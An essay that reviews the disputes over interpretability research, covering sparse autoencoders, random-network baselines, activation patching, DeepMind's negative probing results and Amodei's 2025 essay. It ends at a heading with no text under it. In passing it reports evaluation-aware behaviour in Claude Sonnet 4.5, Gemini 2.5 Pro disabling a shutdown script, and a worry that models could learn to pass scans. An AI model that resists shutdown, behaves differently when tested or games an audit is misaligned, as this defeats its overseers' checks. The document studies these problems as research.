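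Casper complained that Anthropic and its staff promoted each new interpretability paper with a string of posts announcing a breakthrough and adding that there was still progress to be made. The posts therefore included caveats, but he saw these as part of the formula. He also suspected Anthropic of orchestrating a New York Times article, *A.I.'s Black Boxes Just Got a Little Less Mysterious*, to appear with the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. Companies often brief reporters before a release, and the paper's acknowledgements do thank a communications team, as well as a policy team that helped write a two-page summary for policy readers. But the Times headline is modest, and Casper himself praised the article for discussing limitations. TIME's headline for Perrigo's article, *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, was bolder and went on to say that a new discovery could change that.

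Safety-washing is a charge about motives, and Casper made it cautiously, writing that he was starting to wonder. The paper's text counts against the crude version of the charge, because a team trying to pass off its work as a safety achievement would be unlikely to write that it had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. The evidence for the charge is the gap between the company's safety justification for the research and what the team chose to test.

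### "Resolved this issue"

Casper said that how Anthropic presented its work had consequences outside the field, and he pointed to a policy memo. Cody Rushing took him to mean a statement in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against strict rules for openly available AI models. The firm wrote that AI safety advocates often call AI models black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", without saying which advancements. The sentence appears in Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry. Another commenter said it also appeared in a letter to President Biden, and that the programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, said he had not proofread it and accepted that the claim was false.

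The dates don't support blaming the Sonnet paper for Andreessen Horowitz's statement to the President. If Anyone Builds It, on its page *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, dates the statement to 2023, and the paper came out in 2024. From this line of research, the firm could have relied at most on the October 2023 result for a one-layer model, which explained nothing about the models the firm wanted to protect. Casper's complaint was about Anthropic's presentation in general, so the dates don't refute him, but he offered no evidence that the firm had read any of Anthropic's work. The firm also had its own reasons for wanting the problem solved.

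Rushing thought the criticism unfair. He agreed that Anthropic overstated how useful interpretability was, but said the company had never claimed to have solved interpretability. He cited the "Inability to Evaluate" passage and a remark by Chris Olah in the New York Times that many challenges lay ahead, though "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thought Andreessen Horowitz was telling "bald faced lies to major governments" and had not been misled by hype.

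Casper called these points basically fair. He conceded that Olah and his colleagues do a good job of saying what remains to be done, and two months later Anthropic published a note by Olah titled "The Next Five Hurdles". But Casper expected that sentences like the first key result contribute to any belief in government that researchers have solved interpretability or certainly will. The two sides were now arguing about framing and implied safety relevance rather than the wording of the caveats. The phrase "interpretable features for large models" can accurately describe what the team found and still lead a minister to think that somebody can now check what a model is doing.

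One commenter thought it reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, so that their sentences would be harder for motivated readers to misuse, but admitted that this might not be worth it. A limitations section near the end of a very long paper doesn't make misuse harder, because readers can quote the first key result without reading that far.

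## Methods that find meaning in untrained networks

Defensive writing can warn readers only about problems the researcher already knows about, and some problems appear only when somebody runs the method where there is nothing to find. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) described one such problem three years before Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet paper, which did not cite it, as Casper complained.

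### One neuron, three meanings

BERT is a Google language model that can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, one from each neuron in its last layer. Bolukbasi's team, also at Google, picked a neuron, listed the sentences that activated it most, and looked for what they had in common. On 164,246 questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On Wikipedia passages, it responded most to historical sentences that open with a date, including one about an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. On sentences from novels, it responded most to descriptions of people taking things from pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had looked only at the Quora questions would have had good examples to support the wrong conclusion that the neuron detects questions about what songs mean.

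The team then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were a neuron's top ten and which were random. Two annotators judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons and 14 per cent of the random sets. The team also tested random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons that nobody had reason to think meaningful, and both annotators found patterns in 82 per cent of those sets. The high rate for neurons is therefore not good evidence that individual neurons are especially meaningful. Goodfire also used random directions as a baseline in 2026.

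BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences change with the dataset. The annotators' judgment also affected the number of patterns reported, since the most generous annotator reported nearly three times as many per set as the strictest.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found words that became steadily more or less common along the same neuron in all four of their datasets, far more often than chance would produce, so they did not conclude that BERT has no meaningful directions. They advised researchers to test every interpretation on several datasets. An author could have worked out the need for that caveat by reasoning alone, but would have found it much harder to guess that a random direction would look as meaningful as a neuron.

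### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on SAEs, using open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model's weights are random before training, so an SAE trained on an untrained model can't be uncovering anything the model has learned.

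The team used three kinds of untrained network. One was Pythia before its first training step. To make the other two, they replaced the trained model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but in one of them they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output). As a control that ought to fail, they also used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

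The researchers trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of text, with dictionaries 64 times as wide as the activations and 32 features active at a time. They picked 100 random features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write an explanation of each. Llama was then given passages with some tokens marked and had to classify, from the explanation alone, whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

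On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and untrained networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for the two. More training data and different dictionary sizes, tested on some of the models, did not change the overall pattern.

The untrained networks did relatively badly among the smallest models, and the gap between them and the trained networks narrowed as the models grew. This matters for hedging because Anthropic's team had run a similar check on a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and the scores there did separate trained from random networks. An honest report of that check in 2023 would have been that the method passed.

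Examining the features themselves reveals what the scores miss. In one randomised network, a feature fired on the token "Stark", whether in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions or Tony Stark. Llama's explanation was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". This label is useless, but the feature does track the token. A network with random weights still processes the same token in much the same way each time, so its activations retain information about the token that an SAE can recover. Heap's team suggests that language is already sparse, since most words are rare, and that random layers preserve this structure or even sharpen it. The team found some support for both ideas in small-scale simulations but left open which matters more.

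They also measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers handle more abstract things, while in the randomised networks it stayed low. Only the trained network produced features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. Training therefore does change the features that SAEs find, but averaging the explanation scores hides the difference.

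Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores do not prove that SAEs learn more from a trained model than from a random one, not that SAEs learn nothing more. They tested one family of models, mostly with one explainer, and they ask other researchers to include randomised networks as a routine baseline. The first version of the paper, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The January 2026 revision has a new title and attributes the problem to the metrics. The new title is still less qualified than the abstract, which says the scores are similar "in many settings".

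The Claude 3 Sonnet paper's best general evidence was that a language model could explain randomly chosen features better than randomly chosen neurons. That comparison still stands, but it can't show that the features reflect what Sonnet learned, because both the features and the neurons came from a trained network. The steering results are less vulnerable to this objection, since an untrained network has no ability to run code that a "code error" feature could break or repair.

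### A dead fish in a brain scanner

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem in 2009, when a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the pictures. A scan measures thousands of places at once, and if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false positive, 10,000 of them will produce about ten. The team had deliberately left out the correction for this.

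Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that almost all of their own field's methods have the same problem. They took a BERT model with entirely random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the main patterns in those activations had a statistically significant correlation with whether the review was positive, and a probe trained on them did better than guessing. This is probably because, as with the "Stark" feature, "excellent" and "awful" produce different activations even in an untrained network.

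They list similar findings for saliency maps (pictures of which parts of an input mattered), for SAEs and, from their own earlier work, for attempts to find the circuit behind a behaviour. They trace these failures to what statisticians call non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the same observations equally well. This problem is more fundamental than the salmon problem, which had a standard correction, because collecting more data of the same kind won't help distinguish between the explanations.

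For the crudest failures they propose a test. A researcher applies the method to the real network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Méloux's team used 20 copies, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A finding therefore passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if it beats all 20.

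They tried this on three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. The later layers showed a clear upward trend.
- **Grammar.** Probes that identify parts of speech passed only in the middle layers, and the effects were much smaller than a comparison with guessing had suggested.
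- **Geography.** Probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name passed in the final layers of a small Pythia model. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings, which already held some geographical information.

Some findings therefore fail the test and others pass, as they should if the test is useful. The sentiment result shows that this probe, on 1,000 sentences, is poor evidence that BERT learned about sentiment, but it doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about it. Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test "a very low bar". A method can easily beat random networks and still give the wrong explanation of a trained one.

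### Stating what was measured

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Position* (February 2026), also try to fix the language of claims. They want researchers to state the estimand (the exact quantity the study tries to measure), the intervention class (the changes to the model that the claim is about), and the equivalence class (all the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart).

They sort evidence with a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, using refusal as their example. The first rung is association. If a probe can tell from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a harmful request, that supports "refusal is decodable from this layer" but not "the model represents refusal here". The second rung is intervention. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that supports a claim about the prompts and changes tested, but not a claim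 to have found *the* refusal mechanism, since another route through the network might also produce refusals. The top rung is counterfactual and concerns what would have happened on one particular prompt, such as a successful jailbreak, if the activations had been different.

Their checklist can be applied to the sentence "This feature represents deception". Suppose the only evidence is that a language model's label for the feature predicts where it fires. The rewritten claim would read something like this:

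> In one SAE, trained on one layer of one model, the label "deception" predicts which unseen English passages activate this feature better than chance. This is an association, since we did not change the feature and count the model's lies. The feature may respond to vocabulary that is common in stories about betrayal, and another SAE might divide the same activations differently. We did not test whether features from an untrained network would score as well.

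This claim is much better, though no one would use it as a title. Its last sentence is there only because of the work on random networks. The checklist usefully asks authors which alternatives they have not ruled out, but an author in 2022 could have filled it in conscientiously without thinking of the alternative that sentence addresses.

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 186 claims from 50 papers, and 53.5 per cent could be read as saying more than the method supports. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3 per cent) as elsewhere (52.9 per cent). If that is right, it is evidence against the view that abstracts overclaim while the rest of the paper is careful.

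The figure is uncertain, though, because the rate ranged from 34 to 66 per cent across seven models that graded the same claims under identical conditions. The grading rules also treated "may encode" as equal in strength to "encodes", so the audit measures the strength of researchers' verbs and captures almost none of their hedging. Joshi's team warns against citing the figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable, and notes that one paper with overstrong language held up when several groups replicated it.

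The proposal also classifies "encodes" inconsistently. Its grading rules put the word on the top rung, so a probing paper that used it scored as overclaiming by two rungs. Its checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" on the bottom rung, where the same paper would pass. Researchers can hardly match their wording to their evidence until they agree on what terms like this mean.

### When a good explanation fails the test

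Critics can also define an error so broadly that the definition includes sound work. One side made this charge in a dispute over activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one input while copying in activations from a run on another. If the answer changes to match the other input, the copied activations seem to carry the relevant information. A group at Stanford had developed a way to search for a single direction in the model's activations along which this copying works.

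In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use a network small enough to check by hand to show how that search can go wrong. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first value has no connection to the output, the second is zero for every input, and the third carries x to the output. If we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5, but only along the diagonal between the first and second values, the difference of 4 in the first value becomes a rise of 2 in each. The hidden values are then (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the run on 5, although the patch leaves the third value unchanged.

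They found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the task where Mary and John go to a shop. Copying all the activations inside one layer moved the model 8 per cent away from the wrong name. Copying only a single direction inside that layer, however, removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. When they took out the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the figure fell to 13.5 per cent. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream scored 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse the preference on average, and kept most of its effect when they made the same change.

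The Stanford group, which includes Christopher Potts, replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They applied the same treatment to the third hidden value in the small network, which everybody agrees is the correct explanation. Part of its direction also has no effect on the output. With that part removed, patching 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the correct explanation also counts as an illusion.

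Removing part of a direction shortens it, and the result depends on whether it is then rescaled to full length, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code. The reply says that rescaling would make the result worse, but it brings the output back to 5, so the good direction passes the test. The diagonal also passes, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this example, with or without rescaling. Makelov's team had partly conceded the point in a footnote, calling the distinction between the directions in the small network "artificial" because rotating the hidden values makes the diagonal the faithful one. They argued that no such simple rotation would explain away the GPT-2 result.

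Wu and colleagues made the more practical objection that a second experiment by Makelov's team, on factual recall, fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which invites overfitting. They also reject the word "illusion" altogether, arguing that a direction that can change the output is a fact about the network's geometry, even if the network doesn't normally use it. I think whether the network normally uses the direction matters too much to drop the word, at least for anyone who wants to know what the model does when nobody is patching it.

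Both sides qualified their criticism. Makelov's team write in their abstract that their findings do not make this kind of patching unfit for interpretability, and they point to a case where it succeeds. Wu's team call the work they criticise extremely valuable and thank all three of its authors for comments on a draft. Wu's team also reran the GPT-2 experiment and got about the same result. The patch inside the layer changed the model's answer only 4 per cent of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov's team preferred to measure the shift in the model's preference, because several parts of a network often share a job and three such shifts together would change the answer.

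## Google DeepMind's report that its method lost to simpler ones

Casper had been asking since 2023 for tests against simpler methods. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published such a test in a post called *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. SAEs did worse than the simpler methods. A downstream task is one that can be described without mentioning interpretability. The team had spent much of the previous year on SAEs and had a stake in the outcome, because it had built Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models that other researchers widely used.

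The team had no list of a model's true concepts to check SAE features against, so it looked for a practical task to test SAEs on. It reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard safety problems, they should already let researchers do something that was difficult without them.

### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect from a model's activations whether a user wants help with something harmful, even when the user hides the request in a jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's refusals). The team expected SAEs to do well. An ordinary linear probe uses all the activations, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team hoped that a probe limited to a few SAE features would have to rely on the concepts that matter and so perform better on unfamiliar data.

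The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking how many words a dangerous request contains. The 3,850 prompts in the shifted test set came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training set, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous request.

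The ordinary probe, on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, was almost perfect, with an AUROC (the ranking score that Heap and colleagues also used) of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the shifted test. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that combined several features could, with about five features being enough according to the results section and about twenty according to the summary. But these probes got distinctly worse on the shifted test, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

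The team wondered whether its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so it trained them further on chats. This closed about half the gap, and in some cases the best single feature performed nearly as well as the ordinary probe. The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which had lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. AUROC fell by about 0.002 or less on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on the shifted test, or 0.039 after the chat training.

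SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, an SAE feature for question marks separated the two classes very well, which led the team to realise that only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this clue and others like it before the final comparison. It points out that this biases the comparison against SAEs, since the ordinary probe might otherwise have learned the same misleading clues. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods could spot such problems about as well.

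### What the negative result left open

In the post's opening summary, the team speculates that the field has over-invested in SAEs, but adds that SAEs are not useless and that people should not all stop working on them. The team gave SAE research lower priority "for the moment" and kept SAEs as one tool among several.

Google DeepMind called its probing results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. Other groups had reported disappointing results on steering models and making them forget dangerous material, and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found that ordinary probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. But an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse had found a slight advantage for SAEs.

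The team also came to doubt its prediction. With enough data, a probe stops fitting random noise, so its performance on new data depends on whether it has learned the real signal or a clue that works only in the training set. An SAE may have features for both, and limiting the number of features a probe can use does not favor the right ones. "Harmful intent" may also be a loose human judgement with no simple counterpart in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would lack a feature for it.

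Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, made a stronger version of this objection. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations into human concepts with nothing missing, its sparse probes might still do no better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use few concepts, which is not really a question about SAEs. Another commenter suggested that a model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the labellers', and that a fairer test would use SAEs to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

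Nanda replied that he had changed his mind for several reasons together, and that it was awkward to report the overall change alongside just one of them. He still counted the gap against SAEs, because a safety team needs to detect harmful intent whether or not the model represents it as a tidy concept.

Marks thinks that when a method that needs no interpretability wins, researchers should lower their estimate of interpretability as a whole. He counts a probe used only as a classifier as such a method. If he is right, the DeepMind team drew too narrow a conclusion when it treated its result mainly as a reason to choose different tools.

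### AxBench and the argument over labels

Two months before DeepMind's post, the Stanford group that had argued with Makelov's team about "illusions" released a broader test, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It compared SAEs with about a dozen other methods on two Gemma 2 models, at two layers in each. The group took 500 concepts for each layer from the public labels of Gemma Scope features, and gave the methods that needed training 144 examples per concept, half of them negative.

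For detection, each method had to recognise text that involved the concept. The test included traps, in which a related word appeared in a different sense. For steering, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f), and the overall score was

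3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is a harmonic mean, so it is zero if any rating is zero. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignored the user's question would score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the Stanford group's new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
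| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The detection scores suggest that the labels caused much of the problem. When the researchers ignored the label and picked the feature that best matched their examples, the SAE score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is only slightly better than counting words, which doesn't require looking inside the model. However, word counts may have benefited from quirks in text that a language model wrote.

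The steering results are less one-sided than the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Prompting won easily, and the difference between averages also beat SAEs. But SAEs steered better than four other methods that work on activations, including the linear probe, which was one of the best detectors.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the discussion, near the end of the paper, that the poor SAE scores are partly due to the labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. In the abstract, they write only that SAEs "are not competitive". So the critics' most important caveat was about as hard to find as the one Templeton and colleagues put under "Inability to Evaluate".

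SAE researchers Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov addressed this weakness in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025). They argued that the text that activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature will do when amplified. They chose features by their influence on the model's output, and reported that this closed most of the gap. Their argument is also consistent with a puzzling result in AxBench, where the features that were better at detecting a concept were slightly worse at steering towards it.

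In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had given Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They looked for features active in posts with a given tag, kept the 50 best matches, and steered Gemma 2 9B with them. On several of the site's forums, the scores roughly matched AxBench's figure for LoRA and were far above earlier SAE scores.

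Jørgensen and Hansen rightly call this a partial rebuttal, since prompting still won. AxBench also tested SAEs on concepts drawn from a long list, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested the most promising features. They took the LoRA score from AxBench's original concepts, and it might have improved, as prompting did, with the simpler Stack Exchange labels. They say in their title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", which is true of some baselines but not of prompting, the simplest. In the body of the paper they are franker, describing steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and expecting it to be more useful for research than in products.

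Other 2026 results are mixed. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual practice of choosing the features with the highest statistical scores works poorly, and that adding closely related features should help. This supports the view that early tests underestimated SAEs for steering. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used artificial data whose true features the researchers knew in advance. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

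That second result matters for the claim that SAEs are good at discovery, which even DeepMind's team still accepted. An SAE can find a real and surprising feature while missing most of the others, so finding nothing alarming in its dictionary would be weak evidence that the model contains nothing alarming. SAEs may work better on real models than on artificial data.

### The pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025 the Google DeepMind team extended its argument from SAEs to the whole field in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team said it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It asked researchers to name a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then choose a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that would show progress towards the goal. It recommended trying the easiest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning,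 and building something more complicated only when these fail.

Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved perfectly on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. In a footnote, the team acknowledges that the direction might also carry concepts related to misbehaviour, so that removing it caused the bad behaviour rather than revealing it, but doubts that this happened here.

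In another example the team didn't need to look inside the model at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read its reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even then.)

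The team concedes much to the critics. It writes that it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by judging SAEs on how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations. It also writes that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little about whether SAEs would work. It no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour, and it thanks Casper, Potts and several others for making these points earlier.

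Google DeepMind's report also sets a standard for claims like "This feature represents deception". According to the team, showing that a feature has a causal effect and that its examples suggest a certain meaning is weak evidence. The team prefers predictions about behaviour that don't mention features, such as "this change will make the model blackmail people more often". But it mostly criticises how it chose and measured its own research, and says little about how the field presented results to the public.

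### The case for trying to understand everything

In a comment under the post, AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to asking for a practical payoff in advance. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, and that they would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The team had partly granted this, writing that some of the field should pursue open-ended work but that its members disagreed about how much.

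Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, denied that the ambitious programme had failed. He pointed to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and argued that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going wrong. A commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, since it contains so much of the world's detail. David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered Nanda at a conference workshop with the history of Venetian glassmaking, whose transformation in the seventeenth century reminded him of the field today. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published later that month, argued that both camps had recognised something important and both had missed something.

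*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a more pointed objection. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and under DeepMind's rules they must compete on tasks where less demanding methods are also allowed. The work that survives will be whatever scores best on the metric, even if it doesn't explain the model. This danger is real, because a method could lose every comparison that researchers can score today and still be the only one that works on a model whose behaviour and written reasoning nobody can trust.

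Google DeepMind answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one such exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and other teams tried to find it. SAEs were useful, but the teams could also search the training data, which included documents that gave the goal away, and Marks reports that an ordinary search by meaning was a good baseline. It is hard to design a test with a known answer that simpler methods cannot find.

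### How well the field corrected itself

The field seems to have corrected itself quickly. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet paper appeared in May 2024, AxBench in January 2025, and DeepMind's negative result that March. People with a stake in SAEs helped. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues thank Nanda for suggestions about choosing SAE features, and both Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a lead author of the March post, worked on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes that study's later results as "substantially more negative" than those first posted. The researchers had wanted SAEs to win, but they write that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

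Critics and practitioners were not always separate camps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Casper as an author alongside researchers from Anthropic and DeepMind. Even Dan Hendrycks, who has attacked the whole programme, thanked Nanda for the December post and remarked that "Most people pivot quietly."

Hendrycks added that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable, and that was why he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of problems in AI safety. Potts had warned publicly in August 2024 that the field was converging on SAEs without a record of successes to justify it. He recalls that people gave little weight to unfavourable evaluations until prominent SAE researchers began to agree with them. Potts is not neutral, since AxBench was one of those evaluations, but the order of events fits his account. The arguments for baselines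 were available long before the most influential researchers acted on them.

The charge that the correction followed years of safety claims fits interpretability in general better than it fits SAEs, since the March post came only seventeen months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. DeepMind's experiments tested the usefulness that many readers had inferred from the Sonnet paper. They did not refute the paper's wording, which included a disclaimer about safety.

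The difference in publicity is harder to excuse. The Sonnet paper had Golden Gate Claude and press coverage. The team released the March result as informal notes that it did not consider a good fit for a paper. Nanda did publicize his change of view in an essay on deceptive AI, a conference talk and a long podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2025. These reached large audiences by the standards of AI safety, but mostly people who already follow the subject. A newspaper reader who learned in 2024 that researchers had begun to understand the inner workings of AI models would probably not have come across any of them.

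The correction also came from a different company than the best-known claims. Anthropic was still citing SAE features in its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That is consistent with DeepMind's findings, because DeepMind's team still recommends SAEs for work like examining a strange episode for clues. But a reader of Anthropic's reports could easily miss how SAEs had done against simpler methods elsewhere.

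Some researchers, by contrast, read too much into DeepMind's posts. Potts describes the turn against SAEs as abrupt and says that the posts made many people he knows more sceptical of interpretability as a whole, which the experiments could not justify. In August 2025 he had written that the field had more and more success stories, but that its researchers were still dismissed outright. Some people drew a stronger conclusion than the DeepMind team had, even though the team put its main caveat in the summary at the top of the March post, where hardly any reader could have missed it.

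## Dario Amodei's 2025 essay and the researchers who promised less

In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had not shown any feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to be useful for safety. Eleven months later, their chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that recent progress made him feel the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". Most earlier disputes were about what readers might infer about safety from a technical result, but Amodei openly claimed that interpretability was valuable for safety and asked governments and competitors to act on that claim.

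### What Amodei argued

Amodei thinks that nobody can stop AI from advancing, but that people can influence the order in which things happen. He wants researchers to understand AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. Developers can look for deception by talking to a model, but he compares this to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers can find jailbreaks only by trying them, whereas someone who could see inside the model might be able to block them all. He also notes that the law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, so they cannot use a model nobody can explain.

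Amodei proposes an "MRI for AI", a scan that would have a high probability of finding a tendency to lie, a desire for power, vulnerability to jailbreaks and many other problems. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct the problems, and scan it again. In a footnote, he adds that they should be very hesitant to train a model on the scan's results, because it might learn to pass the scan while still having the problems. Even consulting the scan too often during training would gradually make it less useful as an independent check.

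### Results, hopes and dates

The essay mixes reports of results with hopes and forecasts, and some of the results are more solid than others. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He seems to be counting every entry in the largest dictionary, though only about 12 million of them worked. He does repeat the caveat that most of the model's concepts have probably not been found yet.

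He also describes circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Amodei says researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions. Towards the end he writes that a year earlier nobody could trace the thoughts of a neural network and "today we can". His statement about the number of circuits is fair, but this later claim leaves out how few thoughts anyone had traced.

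Amodei's evidence of practical use is a single exercise in which some of the successful teams had help from interpretability tools. It is apparently the hidden-goal exercise that Google DeepMind's team also cited. He doesn't oversell it, and he asks "So what?" about the whole list of discoveries, answering that a gap remains between the theory and its practical value.

Amodei makes three kinds of statements about the future. He calls the brain scan a "long-run aspiration". He forecasts that interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years (by 2030 to 2035), and says he would "bet strongly" on it. He also sets a goal for Anthropic, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

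The goal is at least three years earlier than the forecast, though both describe much the same ability. Amodei set the goal by when the tool would be needed, since he also forecasts in the essay that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He is open about this, and it is why he calls the situation a race. But someone who reads only that Anthropic aims to detect most problems by 2027 could easily mistake that goal for what the company expects.

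Amodei's goal of detecting most problems is hard to check, because someone has to count the problems a tool missed. One way is to plant flaws in a model, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that ordinary training produces.

Amodei is most restrained about the law. He advises against requiring companies to scan their models, because the practice is so immature that it isn't clear what a law should require. Yet he cites the unfinished scan in arguing for American export controls on chips, a policy he had long supported. He writes that a lead of one or two years over China could decide whether the scan is ready in time. He also tells competitors that Anthropic will look for a commercial advantage in interpretability, so he had a business interest in the field as well as a concern for safety.

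### Nanda's reply

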